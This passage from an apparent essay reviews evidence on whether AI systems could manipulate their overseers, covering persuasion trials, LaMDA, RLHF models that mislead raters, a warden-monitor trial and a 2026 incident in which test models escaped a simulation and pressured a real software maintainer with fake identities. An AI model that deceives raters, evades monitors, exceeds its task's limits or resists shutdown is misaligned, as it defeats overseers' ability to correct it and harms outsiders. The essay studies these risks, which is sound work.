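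The instructions to manipulate made a difference only on health topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards may have made the model stiffer there, and participants did find it repetitive and less helpful. On the other topics, the model was almost as persuasive when it used few pressure tactics, so learning to watch for them would have given an overseer little protection. The trial had no human persuaders, so we can't tell from it whether a person would have done as well.

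### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), published before most of these results, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". This would weaken the case for worrying about overseers. They think humans are already close to the limit in persuasion, with chance accounting for most of the rest. They also criticise earlier tests in which participants who agreed with the AI gave up nothing, or only a £20 bonus that went to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They add that AI will be much easier to control if concern about superhuman persuasion turns out to be unfounded.

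The policy experiments don't test this prediction, because participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The donation experiment hardly tests it either, because it asked for at most £1 for a good cause, which is the kind of test Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected. But its result is evidence against their reasoning. If trained humans were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI could not have raised three times as much as professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the limit is much lower when people are asked to act against their own interests, and no trial here rules that out.

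The quiz comes closer, since people who believed Claude when it misled them lost money. But the people Claude outperformed were online workers with no training in persuasion, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the right answer, so they didn't know they were acting against their interests.

Overseers are more likely to make this kind of mistake, by approving a release that looks safe, than to knowingly harm themselves. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about people who can see how an action will harm them, overseers could still be vulnerable to manipulation.

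### From volunteers to overseers

Several writers doubt that we can learn much from the trials about persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects, and he finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's advantage over professionals carries over outside the lab, and thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. AISI (2026), in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, lists real cases of people using AI for influence, including extremist recruitment, but cautions that such cases don't show how effective it was.

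One likely reason for the gap is that, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation with a persuader unless someone pays them. This protects voters more than it does overseers, whose employers pay them to read what the AI writes.

In other respects, overseers are better placed than the participants, who were online volunteers with no duty to resist and little or nothing to lose. Knowing more about the topic helped participants only slightly, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew relatively much. But overseers can run tests, whereas the quiz takers could not even search the web. Approving a release also depends more on technical evidence than a view on policy or charity does. Overseers also know they are dealing with an AI, although Hackenburg and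 colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

The most important limitation is that the researchers told the AI to persuade. The trials are therefore evidence about whether an AI could change an overseer's mind, but offer little evidence about whether it would try. Google DeepMind's simulations suggest how much the instructions matter. In conversations with simulated participants, 1.9% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it only had to help them decide, 22.3% when it had a side to argue for, and 64.5% when it was also instructed to manipulate.

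## People with a decision to make: trials and incidents

Four other cases are closer to real oversight than those trials. In each, a person had to make a judgement or decide whether to give permission, and an AI influenced the decision or tried to. In three of them, nobody had told the AI to persuade anyone.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing a chatbot system called LaMDA for discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings. The Washington Post reported in June 2022 that he had taken his evidence to Google executives, who investigated and dismissed it. He had also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and fired him that July.

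Lemoine was an overseer, since his job was to judge LaMDA's output, but he had no power to release it or change what it could do. He could only lobby the people who had that power. Among other things, he asked Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. If Google had agreed, LaMDA's answers would have limited how the company could test it.

Google had trained LaMDA to hold sensible and interesting conversations, not to persuade anyone. Systems of this kind tend to accept whatever a question assumes. In the transcript Lemoine published, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees, and later writes that it has a deep fear of being switched off. A model trained on human writing is likely to answer such questions this way, whether or not it feels anything.

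This looks more like error than manipulation, because nothing indicates that LaMDA was pursuing an aim. But it shows that technical knowledge is not enough to protect an overseer. Lemoine knew far more about chatbots than most people, and a system much weaker than today's still changed his mind on a question that nobody had asked him to investigate. He was only one of many people who tested LaMDA, though, and he told the Post that he reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist. His case became famous because it was unusual, so we can't use it to estimate how often testers are swayed.

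Lemoine's belief had little effect on LaMDA because other people made the decisions. Google had in effect separated the job of talking to the AI from the power over it, as a prison does when it doesn't give its psychologists the keys. The executives also had good reasons to reject his claim, since a sentient product would have caused legal and commercial problems. They might have been less sceptical of a tester who was convinced that LaMDA was safe to sell.

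### Raters who approve wrong answers

In items 18 and 20 of his list, Yudkowsky predicts that training on human ratings will reward answers that merely look right. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because paying people to rate every output would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. They then adjust the original model until its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

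In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model harder to judge. They trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

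After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. The table shows how often people misjudged outputs, whether right or wrong, and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Task | What the training score was based on | Misjudged outputs, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
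| Reading | Ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot users' general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a student thought to run. In the reading task, the model had become better at defending wrong answers. Its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and the evidence it made up was more convincing.

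The readers and students were doing an overseer's job, but the models weren't trained on their judgements. The reward models for the reading task learned from other people's ratings. For programming, Wen and colleagues used two simple tests in place of human judgement, after noticing that the students wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The models therefore learned to exploit weaknesses in one set of judgements that also appeared in the judgements of people who had played no part in the training. Item 20 leads us to expect this if raters' mistakes follow shared patterns.

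Nothing in the standard process stopped this. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted, but it did little better than chance on these models. Training on correctness itself made the model right more often, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. But developers can train this way only when they can reliably check the answers, and those are the cases where they least need raters.

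Critics argued in 2025 that bugs in the experiment's code had produced at least some of the effect, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models were also far smaller than today's, and three minutes is little time to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words. But more time and help may not be enough. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites two recent studies in which people were bad at spotting sabotaged work even with an AI's assistance.

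### An AI that warns the person

Another kind of help is an AI that watches for manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested one in a hidden-goal trial with 120 people. Each participant chatted with an AI before making four decisions: which of two candidates to hire, which of two strategies to present to a board, which of three funds to invest in, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. For two of the decisions, chosen at random, the AI had instructions to steer the participant towards a particular choice, such as the weaker candidate or access to their entire home folder. For the other two, it gave honest help.

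Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It could not block or change what the steering AI wrote. The steering AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

The file decision was the only one that put participants in the position of an overseer, since they were deciding what an AI could do. In that decision, the warden reduced the steering AI's success by 39 points. The reduction was 45 points for investments, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, though the hiring reduction could have been due to chance.

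Some people would have made the same choice without the steering, so the 65.4% doesn't measure how much the steering changed. Someone who chose between the two candidates by coin toss would hire the weaker one half the time. The fairest comparison would be with people who made the same decisions without an adviser, but the trial had no such group.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations with language models in place of the participants, which allow a rough comparison between honest and steering advisers. With an honest adviser, the simulated participants made the right decision about 93% of the time. With a steering adviser, they made the choice it was steering them toward about a third of the time, so most of those choices were probably due to the steering. However, simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, and these were harder to steer than the real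 participants.

The comparison between people with and without a warden is more reliable, because it doesn't require knowing what anyone would have chosen alone. But it doesn't show why the warden worked. Some of the warden's messages gave advice on the decision itself, such as telling an investor to stick to a calculation that favoured the best fund. So part of the benefit may have come from a second opinion rather than from exposing manipulation.

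The warden also made people warier of honest advice. When the AI was honest, having a warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring conversations, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the file decision, the harm was smaller than it looks, because people who refused an honest request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed.

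Whether a warden helps depends on how often the AI steers. If the AI steers in a share *p* of conversations, then in every 100 conversations the warden prevents 35*p* bad decisions and causes 8.6(1−*p*) new ones. The two numbers are equal when *p* is 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. If the AI steers less often than that and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more harm than good. In the trial, the AI steered in half the conversations. An overseer would hope for a much lower share, but giving in to a dangerous AI could also be far worse than turning down a useful one. If it is ten times as bad, the warden does more good than harm once the AI steers in more than about 2.4% of conversations.

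A warden moves some of the trust from the person to another AI. If the warden were trying to manipulate the overseer, it would have a private channel to them and a reputation for being on their side. Participants in the trial rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. Yudkowsky's worry that a checker might make a deal with the AI it checks also applies.

The best reply is that the warden can be a much weaker AI, which developers may find easier to trust. The warden in the trial was an older and less capable model than the steering AI. In the simulations, a weak warden provided most of the protection that a strong one did. Steering succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the steering AI.

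Still, the steering AI had no instructions to get past a warden, and a capable AI that expected one might write messages that look innocent to both the warden and the person reading them. Obvious pressure tactics made little difference on most topics in Google DeepMind's trial, so the AI could also avoid them and give the warden less to notice. The simulations include a boxed AI that asks its safety operator for internet access, but that operator is a language model, and nobody has yet tested whether a warden would help a human gatekeeper.

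### The July 2026 incident

The steering AI in the warden trial was following instructions, but in July 2026, AI systems that AISI was testing tried to deceive people without being told to. The test was a cybersecurity challenge to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of these runs an AI went outside the simulation and took actions against real people or organisations.

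AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

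The maintainer had no part in the test and no authority over the AI, so this was not an attempt to manipulate an overseer. The overseers were AISI's own staff, and the report describes no attempt to persuade them. The AI didn't need to, because nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual internet traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the failure common to this and other recent incidents was the lack of monitoring.

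Unlike the persuasion trials, the incident bears on whether an AI will try to manipulate people when nobody asks it to. AISI says it never instructed the AI to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It also says its own choices helped make this possible. It had switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards and left internet access open so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But the AI sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

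Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures these human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She is right that the goal came from people, and nothing in the report suggests that Mythos 5 was seeking power or freedom for itself. But AISI had asked it to break into a simulated network, not to pressure a stranger. The argument about overseers applies whenever a person stands between an AI and whatever it is trying to do, as the maintainer did here and a safety reviewer often would, even if the AI has no exotic goals.

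Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws a gloomier conclusion from the similar behaviour of several developers' models. He points out that the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this and still haven't done so.

AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that the people were real. If it had sincerely taken them for part of the test, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A sincere mistake therefore can't fully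 explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulated test in which the model could not reach any real people. AISI saw malicious actions outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it saw them in 2 of 500.

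The maintainer's refusal is only mildly reassuring. Maintainers expect strangers to send them bad code, and this one lost nothing by saying no. An overseer who has worked with an AI for months and relies on its output would find it harder to refuse. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

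One refusal is also weak evidence of how often such attempts would work inside an AI company. Levy and colleagues report that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI surveyed eight experts, who thought on average that persuasion by a misaligned AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points. The experts' estimates for a single scenario ranged from under 5 to over 30 points.
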